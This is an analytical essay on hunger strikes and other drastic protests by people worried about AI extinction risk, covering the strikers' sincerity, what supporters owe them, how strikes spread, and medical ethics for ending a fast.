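Most people who say that AI may kill everyone keep ordinary jobs and don't go on hunger strike. Critics can argue that these people either don't really believe it or are failing to act on their belief.

The challenge is weak against a person who isn't on hunger strike, because very few people go on hunger strike, even over things they sincerely believe. It is harder to answer when someone expects a catastrophe soon and has done nothing about it.

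### Who has made the challenge?

In his statement for his first AI hunger strike, Guido Reichstadter called on everyone who understood the danger to speak out with courage, writing, "Let us act as if this emergency is real." A LessWrong user reposted the statement in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*.

On the sixteenth day of that fast, he told an interviewer it was "a good question" why Eliezer Yudkowsky was not on hunger strike too. He answered that "people can find many different reasons not to do things." This implies that the reasons are excuses, but people can also have good reasons for not acting.

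People who dislike the whole movement make the same challenge. When users of the technology forum Hacker News discussed the essay *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence* in April 2026, one of them, PaulHoule, wrote that anyone who really believed Yudkowsky "wouldn't just be posting on lesswrong" but would be taking direct action.

People were asking this question before the hunger strikes began. After a March 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, an Effective Altruism Forum user asked why the community wasn't using direct action, including civil disobedience, to secure a pause. In another post on the forum, a writer from the climate movement urged people worried about AI to leave their computers and take to the streets, arguing that "the urgency just isn't showing" until they do.

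In December 2026, Pho reported that a gap remained between how urgent AI safety advocates considered the problem and how open they were to drastic measures. Activists had by then marched, blocked doors and fasted, so the gap was narrower than in 2023. But only one person is known to have joined Elliot Callender's fast by skipping more than Thanksgiving dinner, and she planned to stop after four days.

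### Hunger strikes, blockades and violence

"Drastic action" covers very different acts. The forum user who asked about direct action listed acts ranging from picketing AI offices to sabotaging computing equipment. A hunger striker mainly endangers their own health. People who block a doorway inconvenience others and usually break the law, but they needn't hurt anybody. Violence injures or kills people who never agreed to the risk. A person can consistently support one of these and reject the others.

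Some critics skip over these differences. One forum commenter, who said they were not calling for violence, thought it was inconsistent for people who expect extinction to refuse even to discuss violence. They argued that if doom is very likely, anything that prevents or slows it is worth pursuing in expected value.

That argument holds only if violence would reduce the risk. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that it would not, because stopping one company, researcher or data centre leaves everyone else free to continue. He thinks only a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware behind frontier AI could work, and he distinguishes the lawful force used to enforce a treaty from violence by individuals. Most people would also say that attacking somebody for their work is wrong, however high the risk from AI.

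Supporting a hunger strike, or even a blockade, doesn't commit anyone to defending an assault, and this difference has already mattered inside Stop AI. Morgan reports that in November 2025 the group's co-founder, Sam Kirchner, hit its new leader, Matthew Hall, several times in a dispute over money and the group's direction. Hall said Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him and reaffirmed its commitment to non-violence. PauseAI condemned his actions.

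Yudkowsky's essay also partly answers Reichstadter's question about him. If stopping a single company wouldn't change much, there is little point in fasting to make Anthropic stop. But this reasoning doesn't apply to every hunger strike. Samuel Shadrach fasted for a treaty, and Michaël Trazzi asked DeepMind to stop on the condition that its competitors did too. Yudkowsky would need another reason not to fast for the treaty he wants.

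### What does it show if somebody doesn't strike?

A hunger strike can be strong evidence that someone is sincere, but not going on one is almost no evidence that they are insincere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 sincere believers would go on hunger strike, compared with 1 in 20,000 people who only pretend to believe. An observer who is 50% confident that a person is sincere should become only slightly less confident, at about 49.98%, if that person doesn't strike, because almost no one in either group would.

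The result is very different for easier acts. If 90% of sincere believers would at least write to a politician or give some money, and only 10% of pretenders would, then the observer's confidence that someone who has done neither is sincere should fall from 50% to 10%. So the challenge is much stronger against people who do nothing at all than against people who don't go on hunger strike.

Even complete inaction may have causes other than disbelief. Hall told a student newspaper that when people get too scared "they just kind of shut down", and that they still have to get on with their daily lives. In a thread on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a commenter argued that people don't react to extinction risks in proportion to their scale, since nuclear weapons also threatened everyone on Earth yet didn't cause worldwide riots against their creators. Someone replied that the cases differ, partly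 because a country whose enemy has nuclear weapons has a reason to want its own, and partly because the public learned of the close calls only much later. These differences make nuclear weapons an imperfect comparison, but the commenter's general point about scale is still plausible.

### Do the usual reasons explain restraint or excuse it?

One way to tell a real reason for restraint from an excuse is to ask what would change the person's mind. An excuse would justify doing nothing whatever happened, while a real reason depends on facts that could change and usually leaves the person with something else worth doing.

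Many sympathisers say, correctly, that the size of a threat doesn't determine the right response to it. A deadly illness is an emergency, but refusing food won't cure it. Mikhail Samin, for example, shares the strikers' fears but thought their strikes would fail, which is a consistent position. However, the argument only explains why someone rejects a particular tactic, so anyone who relies on it should be able to name a better one.

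Others hold back because they worry about discrediting the cause. According to Morgan, people in AI safety were cautious about campaigning partly because they wanted to be taken seriously. A commenter on the forum post about direct action feared that blockading OpenAI could make its engineers hostile to safety work, polarise the public, spread a false picture of the problem and make the whole field look crazy.

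The commenter also described the "unilateralist's curse". If many people separately consider a risky action and most decide it would do harm, the few who are most optimistic may go ahead anyway, and everybody bears the consequences. The commenter therefore wanted would-be protesters to consult a larger group first. This is sensible advice for anything that could damage the whole movement, but it can also become an excuse for inaction, since someone in a large group will almost always object.

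The same commenter thought protests against fossil fuel companies were less risky, because experts already agreed about climate change and one more protest wouldn't set the tone for the movement. Both differences have shrunk since 2023, as the heads of the leading labs have signed a statement about extinction and AI protests are no longer new. Someone who held back for these reasons should now be more open to protest. If their view hasn't changed at all, they probably had other reasons. But the worry about looking crazy applies more to a hunger strike than to a march, so they could reasonably join a march and still refuse to fast.

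People also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, which partly explains why some are more alarmed than others. In a 2021 survey of 44 researchers who worked on AI risk, the median estimate of existential risk was 32.5%, with answers from 2% to 98%. But a 2% chance of 8 billion deaths is 160 million expected deaths, so even an estimate that low is a poor excuse for doing nothing. Timing may matter more, because someone who expects the danger in thirty years has good reason to build a career first.

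Differences in skill are a better explanation. A researcher who can make AI systems safer may do more good through research than by protesting, in which case the ordinary-looking job is how they act on their belief. This is also the most convenient reason on the list, particularly for people whose jobs at a frontier lab pay well. Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, argued that Anthropic employees now need "a very strong reason" to think their day job is nearly as useful as spending all their time and social capital pressing their leaders to change course or lobbying politicians for laws against recursive self-improvement (RSI).

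Raemon's challenge is more useful than asking why believers aren't on hunger strike. It calls for a large sacrifice that doesn't endanger anybody's health, and it depends on what a particular employee can do. An employee who thinks their safety research matters more has answered it only if they still think so after comparing the options.

Some people may not have acted because they had no movement to join. Waging Nonviolence (2025) argued that AI safety lacked a well-known leader and a shared story that could turn scattered worries into a movement, and that movements also need money and networks. This helps explain inaction in the years when there were few protests, but it is a weaker explanation now that anyone in San Francisco can find one.

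### Do friends inside the labs hold people back?

Personal ties may also discourage drastic action. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, which counted the company as an ally for most of its history. Some of the people best placed to condemn Anthropic therefore have friends or former colleagues there.

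The protest on 19 November 2026, the day of Anthropic's stock market launch, gives some evidence about why so few believers take drastic action. Two days later, *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) called it encouraging but "way too friendly to Anthropic". Some signs carried inside jokes, and one addressed to the company read, "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". One speaker ended by shouting "shut it down!" to cheers, then grabbed the microphone again to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement (RSI). Tadepalli thought a reporter would see a "family squabble" rather than an emergency.

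Tadepalli attributed the lack of drastic action to friendship, citing a protester named Hu who had told the journalist Michel Justen that "we actually like these people". Hu described Anthropic's staff as thoughtful and often of good character, but added that well-meaning people had done a lot of damage through naivety or motivated reasoning.

Tadepalli also considered a strategic explanation. The organisers might have been right to speak aggressively to regulators and earnestly to sympathetic employees, since attacking the company could alienate staff who care about safety. Tadepalli doubted that it would. As an organiser of the 2022 University of California graduate student strike, Tadepalli had met many students who liked their advisers and worried about those relationships. The strikers didn't soften their message, but they explained that the dispute wasn't personal, and the professors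 Tadepalli spoke to understood.

The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because an Anthropic researcher could reasonably take a protest more personally than an adviser would take a student strike. The students were accusing their university of treating them badly, and their advisers could agree without changing careers. Protesters at Anthropic are accusing the company of endangering everyone, and the friends they hope to keep are helping to build the technology.

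Tadepalli also quotes a New York Times piece in which Jasmine Sun reported that Dario Amodei had urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. If he felt the need to say this, some staff were probably listening. That slightly favours the friendly approach, though it doesn't show that staff listened because the activists were friendly.

The protest is better evidence that friendship softens criticism than that friendship prevents it. AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) reported that the protesters turned out despite the rain. Raemon made a point of crediting Amodei with real convictions, and planned to protest anyway. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, also joined the demonstration. Overton's *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that Coxon had quit in September, warning that AI companies were racing towards systems they feared could become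 uncontrollable.

Other critics were blunter. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The day before the launch, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Nobel and Turing prize winners also signed a "MisAnthropic Statement". But Beff Jezos, a figure in a movement that wants AI to advance faster, signed it too, so fear of extinction can't have motivated every signatory.

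The consistency challenge also applies to the people running the labs. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) notes that leaders of AI companies acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, but say that they can't stop the race and can run it more safely than their competitors. So8res is unsure whether that could make it moral to build the technology, but argues that anyone who takes on the job has an even greater duty to do all they can to change the circumstances. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company was trying to create a "race to the top on safety". Anthropic's leaders have far more power to act on their stated fears than an ordinary LessWrong user.

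### Sincere, fanatical or right?

Observers can draw opposite conclusions when somebody does take drastic action. Reichstadter's appeal suggests that a hunger striker is finally behaving as a believer should. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who reported the post about his strike saw something closer to fanaticism. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, the commenter admitted to being in a cynical mood and suggested that the hidden purpose might be to "demonstrate fealty" to other AI safety radicals.

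That explanation doesn't fit Reichstadter very well, since he had left Stop AI the month before and was acting on his own. But the commenter was right that people sometimes make sacrifices to prove their loyalty to a group. A person can also be both sincere and fanatical. Someone responding sensibly to an emergency differs from a fanatic in having a reasonable belief, and willingness to suffer for a belief doesn't show whether it is reasonable.

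Reichstadter's history makes his strike even less informative about AI. Two months after his 2022 climate fast, he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Techdirt reports that he moved to the Bay Area around 2024 to organise civil disobedience against advanced AI. This doesn't make him insincere, but somebody who takes drastic action for several causes may differ from other believers mainly in their readiness to protest rather than in how dangerous they think AI is.

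Critics also can't consistently argue that AI is safe both because believers who keep eating must be pretending and because believers who go on hunger strike must be mad. If a hunger strike should make an observer less worried about AI, then the absence of one should make the observer slightly more worried.

Coxon's resignation is probably more informative about the danger than a hunger strike, because a researcher at Anthropic may have seen things that protesters outside couldn't. Still, knowing what Coxon saw would be more useful than knowing only that it was enough to make a researcher quit.

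## Should sympathisers publicise, praise or join a strike?

The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who compared Guido Reichstadter's fast to "delusional self-harm" was worried about him. The commenter also worried that some of the forum's readers might stop eating to get the same attention, so they strongly downvoted the post about the fast and reported it to the moderators.

Within days, Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike in London. A forum user said there was now "a very salient example" of one hunger strike inspiring another.

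The commenter was right about the danger of imitation, and about who was likely to imitate Reichstadter, since Trazzi had worked in AI safety. But hiding one forum post would probably have changed little, because Reichstadter was publicising his fast on X and his statement was also on LessWrong.

The moderators don't seem to have banned the subject. Trazzi's statement soon appeared on the forum, below a note that hunger strikes "may become a trend" and a plea for anyone considering one to take vitamins and electrolytes.

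### What is a supporter responsible for?

Sympathisers have supported the AI strikers in several ways, and some strikers have asked for more.

| Form of support | Example | How it could add to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting a statement | Remmelt put Trazzi's statement on LessWrong | Readers may copy the fast |
| Praising courage | Mikhail Samin expressed "deep respect" for the strikers' courage, though he wished they hadn't started | The striker may feel that stopping would let people down |
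| Bringing water or company | An older activist sat with Reichstadter outside Anthropic | The fast may last longer, though it may also be safer |
| Paying costs | Samuel Shadrach said $20,000 would let him fast outside a lab | A strike may happen that otherwise couldn't |
| Fasting in solidarity | Several people skipped Thanksgiving dinner with Elliot Callender | Very little for one meal, more for a long fast |
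| Joining outright | Denys Sheremet joined Trazzi | Another person is in danger, and neither may want to stop first |

A supporter is more responsible for harm if their help caused the fast to start or continue, and if they could easily have foreseen the harm. They are less responsible if their help made the fast safer.

By this standard, bringing water is easy to defend. Thirst kills much sooner than hunger, so withholding water would be a cruel way to try to make someone eat. Keeping a striker company is usually good too, because a regular visitor may notice confusion or weakness before the striker does.

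A visitor's words also matter. A San Francisco Standard reporter watched Reichstadter and Sheremet console each other on a video call. Reichstadter told the story of Sodom, which God agreed to spare if Abraham could find ten righteous people there, and wondered whether Anthropic had "10 people of integrity". Sheremet ended the call by telling him to "keep it up".

Those were kind words from one hunger striker to another, but the advice was riskier for Reichstadter than it would have been for Sheremet, who had said he would stop within three weeks. Reichstadter was nearly two weeks into a fast with no health limit, so continuing could eventually have killed him.

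Praise can have a similar effect. Trazzi wrote during his strike that it was "empowering" to speak honestly and get so much support from people on the street. He still stopped when doctors advised it, but a striker who felt less free to disappoint supporters might carry on.

Praising a striker's honesty or arguments is safer than praising the number of days they have gone without food. A photograph with Pho's article shows Callender near a sign reading "HUNGER STRIKE DAY 8", and Reichstadter updated a similar count on a blackboard. These counts are useful to reporters, but supporters who celebrate each new number are rewarding the striker for prolonging the fast, which makes it more dangerous.

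Praise is also easy to mistake for endorsement. One LessWrong commenter suggested that people who wanted to avoid this could say that some people make major sacrifices wisely and others do so for poor reasons or under social pressure, that these strikes seemed to be the second kind, and that people who care about AI risk should not endorse them.

Paying for a strike carries more responsibility than praising it. Shadrach was already fasting at home when he asked for the $20,000, so a donor would not have been paying him to start. But with the money he could have moved thousands of miles from people who knew him, and he might have felt obliged to give the donor a long strike in return. A donor could have insisted on a doctor and an end date, though a striker who needs the money might agree to terms they don't intend to keep.

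Organisations have a further responsibility, because their members may trust them to have checked the risks. Amnesty International (2024) tells groups that plan civil disobedience to consider their duty of care to the people who act on their calls. The accompanying *Civil Disobedience Risk Assessment Form* (2024) asks for a written assessment of health and safety, legal, financial and reputational risks whenever an organisation considers "organizing, participating, facilitating or endorsing" a specific act.

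Amnesty wrote this guidance for civil disobedience, not hunger strikes, and people don't need to complete a form before sharing a post. But the guidance sensibly recognises that endorsement can endanger people. An AI safety group that praised a hunger strike to thousands of members without finding out whether the striker had a doctor would fail that standard.

### The case for publicity

A hunger strike that nobody hears about harms the striker and achieves almost nothing, and reporters can overlook even a large one. In December 2025, eight Palestine Action activists were on hunger strike in British prisons, and two more had recently stopped. Cammaerts (2025) writes in *The UK media's silence on the Palestine Action activists' hunger strikes* that this was Britain's largest hunger strike since the Irish republican fasts of 1980 and 1981, but that it got little coverage.

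The London Review of Books' *On hunger strike* argues that a hunger striker asks only small things of others, such as speaking about the struggle and acting to keep the striker alive. This is a good reason not to ignore a striker, and it suggests that sympathisers can publicise a strike while also caring about the striker's health.

On the second day of the 2025 strikes, a LessWrong commenter wrote that if the strikes went viral, they would do more to reduce existential risk than most safety researchers do in their whole careers. That could be true of a strike that changed government policy, but going viral isn't enough, because millions of people could see a story about a hunger strike without changing their minds about AI.

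Shadrach wanted viewers of his livestream to think about extinction. Their concern for his health was decent, but ThePrint found that the comments on his channel were more about that than about an AI takeover.

A better approach is for sympathisers to explain in their own words why they fear AI, which gives readers the argument without encouraging a longer fast. They can mention the strike too, but don't have to. Shadrach suggested this himself in *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, where he asked supporters to like and share his videos but added that it "means more when you personally are saying it" than when you just repeat him.

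Publicity can also wait until the striker is eating again. Trazzi's documentary came out almost four months after his fast. In an update to *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, his appeal on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, he reported 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time. That is less than two minutes per view for a 22-minute film, so most viewers saw only a small part of it. He spent about $13,500 on contractors, of which Manifund and a private donor covered $4,500.

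Trazzi considered the main result to be a statement by Demis Hassabis. By Trazzi's account, Hassabis said about two weeks after the film's release that he would pause if everyone else did too. This was very close to the statement Trazzi had fasted for.

If the film led to that statement, it is the best evidence so far that publicising a hunger strike can work. Trazzi thinks it did because friends at DeepMind had sent him many comments about the film. He inferred that people there had watched it and that this had put pressure on Hassabis or prompted a journalist's question. But Hassabis had warned about AI risk for years and might have given the same answer anyway. The promise also has the weakness Samin pointed out during the strike, since it doesn't bind DeepMind unless every competitor stops.

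### How the strikes spread

There have been so few AI hunger strikes that most of the imitation can be traced. Trazzi wrote that he didn't think he would have been outside DeepMind "if it was not for Guido's action". He was partly trying to support Guido Reichstadter, which he compared to helping an ally. Sheremet then joined Trazzi.

The evidence that earlier strikers inspired Shadrach is weaker. ThePrint describes the 2025 strikes as a chain in which each sparked the next, and Shadrach was in contact with the other strikers and interviewed Reichstadter for his channel. But this contact doesn't prove that they inspired him. He did hope to inspire others.

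Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, sat with Reichstadter in September 2025 and told the Standard that she might begin her own hunger strike. She had become worried about AI only about three months earlier, after meeting him and other activists at a protest over immigration policy. Her concerns included jobs, privacy and data centres' energy use.

Sky Parker and the Thanksgiving guests joined Callender's strike in November 2026, and he thanked them in a post that Davis quotes. Most healthy adults can safely skip one dinner to show support, but doing so might encourage the main striker to continue.

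So the commenter who complained to the moderators had identified a real but small effect. In September 2025, one strike led to two others and perhaps a third, but no more seem to have followed from it. Reichstadter himself held the next known strike, a year later.

Whether a chain like this dies out depends on how many people each striker inspires. If the average is one half, a single strike leads to one more in total, because a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one. If the average is 0.9, a single strike leads to nine more. A modest increase in publicity or praise could therefore matter a lot if each striker already inspired close to one other, but nothing suggests that this is the case.

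### How far does research on imitation apply?

Suicide research supports the forum commenter's instinct that making self-harm visible can be dangerous. Researchers have repeatedly found that suicides can rise after prominent news coverage of a suicide, particularly when the coverage is sensational or describes the method. Stories about people who got through a crisis may have the opposite effect.

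The suicide research applies imperfectly to hunger strikes, because most hunger strikers want to live. One of the British prisoners, Muraisi, wrote that her strike was "not about dying". Someone who copies a fixed-length fast is also copying a plan to survive. But a few readers may be in despair and see a respected cause as a reason to harm themselves, and the research applies directly to them.

The self-immolations that followed Thich Quang Duc's are a closer comparison in that people carried them out for political causes. But a hunger strike is much easier to begin and abandon, so publicity might inspire more imitators, with a far smaller proportion of them dying.

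Activists also copy much safer tactics, and the people who start them often hope others will. In February 1960, four black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. Within about two months, students had held sit-ins in dozens of other cities. Hunger strikes can spread across borders too. The London Review of Books reports that prisoners in Italy, the United States and Greece went on hunger strike in solidarity with the British prisoners.

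In cases like these, the imitation that a commenter complains about would count as success for the protest. One LessWrong user saw some value in the AI strikes for a similar reason. The user doubted that the strikes would shut down any companies, but hoped they would prepare people to notice better opportunities for hunger strikes and to expect large sacrifices over AI. Samin replied that a group can learn what a hunger strike would do by studying earlier movements, without attempting one.

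Samin's method is easier and safer, at least as a way to learn. It wouldn't show that AI activists are willing to make sacrifices, but a march or a resignation can show that without anyone going hungry.

The suicide research does apply to how people should write about a strike. They can explain the striker's reasons, say when the fast will end and mention the danger, without glamorising the fast or giving details others could copy. If a striker stops early on medical advice, as Trazzi did, sympathisers can present that as a good decision.

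### Is it wrong to recruit other strikers?

Trazzi hoped that others would follow him. A sceptic on LessWrong worried that they might take greater risks than he did, and doubted that the extra risk would achieve anything. Even if a dozen people were willing to die outside DeepMind, the sceptic wrote, the government might intervene, the public might dismiss them as "loons", or nobody might pay attention.

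Sheremet fasted about nine days longer than Trazzi. He stopped within the limit he had announced for himself, but his longer fast shows that a recruiter can't assume recruits will stop when he does.

The natural reply is that adults can choose for themselves. Sheremet knew what he was joining and could go home at any time. Treating Trazzi as fully responsible for Sheremet's decision would be patronising, as would treating Reichstadter as responsible for Trazzi's.

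That reply shows that recruits may fast if they want to, but not that somebody else should ask them to. If the sceptic was right that more strikers wouldn't help, inviting people to join would expose them to danger without any benefit, even if they all agreed. A recruiter needs good reason to think another striker would make a difference, and should be honest about how uncertain that is.

The reply is also more convincing for a private invitation than for a public appeal. Trazzi could talk to Sheremet every day to check on him. Someone who posts a call on X can't check whether the people answering it are ill, underweight, suicidal or 15 years old. Thomas Sorgen was an experienced activist who could make her own decisions, but a long fast would probably have been more dangerous for her at 71 than for Trazzi at 29.

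In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, Reichstadter praised the 1963 children's march in Birmingham, Alabama, where by his count police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren. He said the march changed how the whole country saw segregation and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. He wasn't proposing that children should fast over AI, but his example shows that a successful movement can put at risk people who are too young for "they chose it" to be much of a defence.

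Tao Roa Lin, who commented on Trazzi's Manifund appeal, wanted people in AI safety to "feel supported to take significant risks" and called the hunger strike a step in that direction. Lin argued that even a 5% chance of everyone dying made such risks reasonable. The merit of this advice depends on the risk and the kind of support. Helping with the rent after a researcher resigns from a lab makes a useful sacrifice easier to bear, whereas applauding a longer fast encourages the striker without protecting them.

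### Have AI safety groups endorsed hunger strikes?

PauseAI defends peaceful protest in general. It says on its website that protesting shows people care enough to spend time and energy on an issue, and that there is no evidence of a backfire effect unless a protest is violent. But the evidence on marches may not apply to hunger strikes, even though a hunger strike isn't violent towards anyone else. Neither PauseAI nor its American counterpart, PauseAI US, appears to have published a position on hunger strikes.

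It is unclear whether Stop AI endorsed Reichstadter's 2025 fast. He left the group in August but was still recommending its website on day 16 of the fast, which shows only that he supported the group.

It is unclear whether any prominent AI safety researcher has publicly endorsed a hunger strike. David Silver's vague sympathy for Trazzi is well short of an endorsement. Eliezer Yudkowsky decided not to fast, but that isn't a statement against fasting.

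An organisation may have good reasons to stay silent, since endorsing a strike could encourage a dangerous fast and condemning it could hurt a person who is already suffering. But the public may not distinguish between activist groups. Trazzi's acquaintance worried that the strikes were making AI activism as a whole look more like Stop AI.

PauseAI and similar groups could avoid some of this difficulty by deciding on a policy while nobody is fasting. They could say, for example, that they will share a striker's arguments and help find a doctor, but won't recruit strikers or promote a fast with no health limit. This policy would be easier to explain to a striker if the group had published it before the fast began.

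## Should sympathisers try to end a strike?

Sympathisers who think a hunger strike is a mistake can decline to promote it, argue with the striker in private, criticise the strike in public, plead with the striker to stop, or find a doctor to give advice. They could also try to stop the fast by force or through the law. These last two options need a much stronger justification than the others because only they take the decision away from the striker.

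Mikhail Samin accepted this distinction. He asked the 2025 strikers several times not to risk their lives, but added that he wasn't saying people shouldn't be allowed to.

### Arguing with the striker in private

At least two people discussed the 2025 strikes with the strikers in person beforehand. Samin asked Guido Reichstadter about his reasoning and came away unconvinced, and an acquaintance told Michaël Trazzi that his plan didn't make sense. Reichstadter and Trazzi both went ahead with their strikes.

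A private conversation before the fast is still the best first step. The would-be striker isn't hungry yet and hasn't announced anything, so they can change their mind without embarrassment. But only people who know about the plan can have this conversation, and nobody else learns from it.

It also helps to suggest something better to do, because somebody who feels a duty to act is more likely to give up a fast if they have another plan. One LessWrong user, who admitted to knowing little about protest, asked Samin to write a post explaining what hunger strikes are good for, why they don't suit AI and which protests do.

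Elliot Callender has promised to stop if he finds a better use for his time, so a friend could end the strike by suggesting one.

During his fast, Samuel Shadrach wrote, "You are welcome to make your arguments for why I should stop," though he warned that he might not respond. He also asked people to trust his preparations and not to ask specific questions about them. This made the invitation less useful, because the danger he was in might have been the best reason to stop, and critics couldn't find out how serious it was.

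### Criticism or solidarity?

Samin's public comments led to the main LessWrong exchange about whether to criticise an ongoing strike. One commenter replied that people should "show some solidarity" with those making a personal sacrifice for their beliefs, instead of undermining them by criticising their approach. The commenter thought a death was unlikely, but expected the strikers or their friends to read the thread.

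Samin replied that it would be very dangerous for a community to avoid saying true things for fear of undermining somebody's sacrifice. Its members would keep making needless sacrifices, some of them harmful to the cause, because nobody would point out the mistake. He wrote that if he ever did something stupid, people should tell him and everyone else, so that others wouldn't repeat it.

The commenter was right that the strikers would read the thread, since Trazzi replied to Samin at length while fasting. But Trazzi thanked Samin for his thoughts and said more public discussion would be useful. Trazzi was only a few days into his fast, though, and a striker in the fourth week might take criticism much harder.

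Strangers can be cruel to hunger strikers, which makes kindness from sympathisers more valuable. ThePrint quotes an X user who told the strikers to "hold your breath and stomp your feet". A striker who gets such messages all day may well feel hurt when sympathisers join in.

The commenter also had a point about undermining the strike. By Samin's own account, a hunger strike needs a group of supporters to succeed. Public criticism from people who share the cause could drive some of them away, so critics could help cause the failure they predict. The effect was probably small in this case, because Samin's main objection was that AI companies wouldn't grant such demands under this kind of pressure, and friendlier comments on LessWrong wouldn't have changed that.

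The case for solidarity weakens as the danger to the striker grows. If a striker is certain to stop within three weeks, as Denys Sheremet had promised to, he is unlikely to die because sympathisers kept quiet. Reichstadter had set no limit, so his friends couldn't safely assume that he would stop in time, and they had more reason to speak up.

Critics could try to meet the objection by waiting until the fast was over, but criticism published in October 2025 would have been too late for Trazzi, who started within days of Reichstadter, and for Sheremet, who joined Trazzi a few days later. Critics also can't send a private message to someone whose plans they don't know about. Samin said that his advice to think about their theory of change for more than five minutes was meant for people who might do something similar in future.

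Timing and privacy solve only part of the problem. They help with doubts about a particular striker's health or motives, which strangers don't need to read. But criticism of hunger strikes as a tactic is most useful in public and early, while other people are deciding whether to start their own.

Samin could still have made his case more gently. He called the strikes "vibe-protesting", and one reader downvoted his comment partly because it seemed to imply that the strikers hadn't thought for five minutes. He denied meaning that, but maintained that they hadn't thought carefully. Respect for the strikers was a good reason to drop the label, but it didn't require him to withhold his argument.

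### Pleading with a striker to stop

Samin also described how a strike can end when the target won't give in. He wrote that a group of supporters often publicly begs the striker to stop and offers some plausible reasons, but that some strikers ignore the pleas and die.

A plea from supporters can work where an argument fails because it gives the striker another reason to stop. A striker who stops without winning a concession may worry about looking defeated or insincere. If supporters have asked them to stop, they can say they are doing it for the movement, without admitting that the strike was a mistake.

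In 1920, Irish republican prisoners in Cork were on hunger strike at the same time as Terence MacSwiney, who was fasting in a London prison. After MacSwiney and two of the Cork prisoners had died, Arthur Griffith, the acting head of the republican government, called on the remaining nine to stop. He told them that they had proved their devotion and should now prepare to live for Ireland. They ended their fast and survived.

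In 1981, Pope John Paul II sent his secretary, an Irish priest named John Magee, to the Maze prison to ask Bobby Sands to end his hunger strike. Sands refused and died about a week later.

These two cases suggest that a sympathiser's authority within the strikers' cause may matter, though they can't establish a rule. Griffith led the movement that the Cork prisoners were fasting for, so he could tell them that they had done enough. Magee had no authority to release Sands from his commitment to his fellow prisoners.

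The AI strikers had nobody in Griffith's position. Reichstadter had left Stop AI before his first AI fast, and AI safety has no leader whom activists generally recognise. Samin's plea was also awkward to follow. He combined it with the claim that the strikes wouldn't work, so a striker who stopped on his advice would have had to accept that the whole effort was misguided.

Sympathisers who want to offer a better way out can do so honestly. Someone who thinks a strike is futile can still tell the striker, "You've shown that you mean it, and we'd rather have you well." This is more convincing if several people the striker respects say it together and promise to help with whatever comes next.

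Pleas have drawbacks too. If a company expects a striker's friends to step in, it has even less reason to respond, which worsens the empty-threat problem. A plea can also become emotional coercion. Telling Reichstadter that fasting made him a bad father would have pressured him through guilt, much as critics accuse hunger strikers of doing to their targets. It is fairer to explain the danger to strikers and tell them plainly that people want them to live.

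Supporters can also make it easier to stop by welcoming the decision. Umer Khalid was the last of the British Palestine Action prisoners still refusing food in January 2026. When he stopped, a filmmaker from the group supporting the prisoners called it "a great relief", according to Trinidad Tribune's *Gravely ill pro-Palestine activist ends hunger, thirst strike in UK prison*. Khalid had already suffered organ failure, so it would have been much better if he had felt able to stop earlier.

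### Getting a doctor's advice

Medical advice is the only outside intervention known to have helped end an AI hunger strike. When two doctors told Trazzi to stop, he could accept their advice without agreeing with Samin about tactics or conceding anything to DeepMind. The San Francisco Standard quoted his announcement: "My hunger strike ends now, but the movement continues."

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Malta, the main international guidance for doctors treating hunger strikers, tells them to explain the risks in plain language, examine the striker at the start and, with the striker's consent, repeat the examination regularly. They may not put undue pressure on the striker to stop, or make treatment conditional on stopping.

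The guidance also calls for doctors to ask strikers privately each day whether they want to continue. Privacy matters because supporters, as well as opponents, can pressure a striker. Callender may find it easier to admit second thoughts away from reporters, fellow protesters and the sign counting his days.

In a prison, the medical staff can arrange all this. A person fasting on a pavement has to find a doctor, so sympathisers can help a great deal by offering to find one and pay for the visits. They can do this without supporting or opposing the strike.

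Offers of help don't always succeed. Sam Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder who hit the group's leader in November 2025, went missing afterwards. He had not been on hunger strike, but his friends had noticed he was under great strain. Wynd Kaufmyn told Morgan that she could see he was depressed and that she wanted to help, "but he was always very guarded". Stop AI has since tried to get its members to look after each other more, with advice from members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. That seems wise, since it is easier to ask a friend how they are coping if the group does so routinely.

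### When can anyone override a refusal?

The Declaration of Malta requires doctors to respect a person's informed and voluntary refusal of food if the person has decision-making capacity, even if they are likely to die. It describes force-feeding such a person as "never ethically acceptable". The World Medical Association adopted the declaration in 1991, mainly with prisoners in mind, and last revised it in 2017. It is ethical guidance for doctors and doesn't override national law.

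The European Court of Human Rights has ruled that force-feeding a hunger striker to save their life can be compatible with the state's duty to protect life, according to *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes*. But a state has a special responsibility for people it has locked up, and the AI strikers were free, so this argument for force-feeding them is weaker.

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Clinicians usually check whether a person can understand the relevant facts, recognise that the facts apply to them, weigh them up and communicate a choice. Under the Malta guidance, a doctor should also explain the risks to a hunger striker and then ask the striker to describe what they have understood. If the striker is a prisoner, at least one other independent doctor should confirm the judgement about capacity, according to the World Medical Association's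 *Declaration of Tokyo* (2019).

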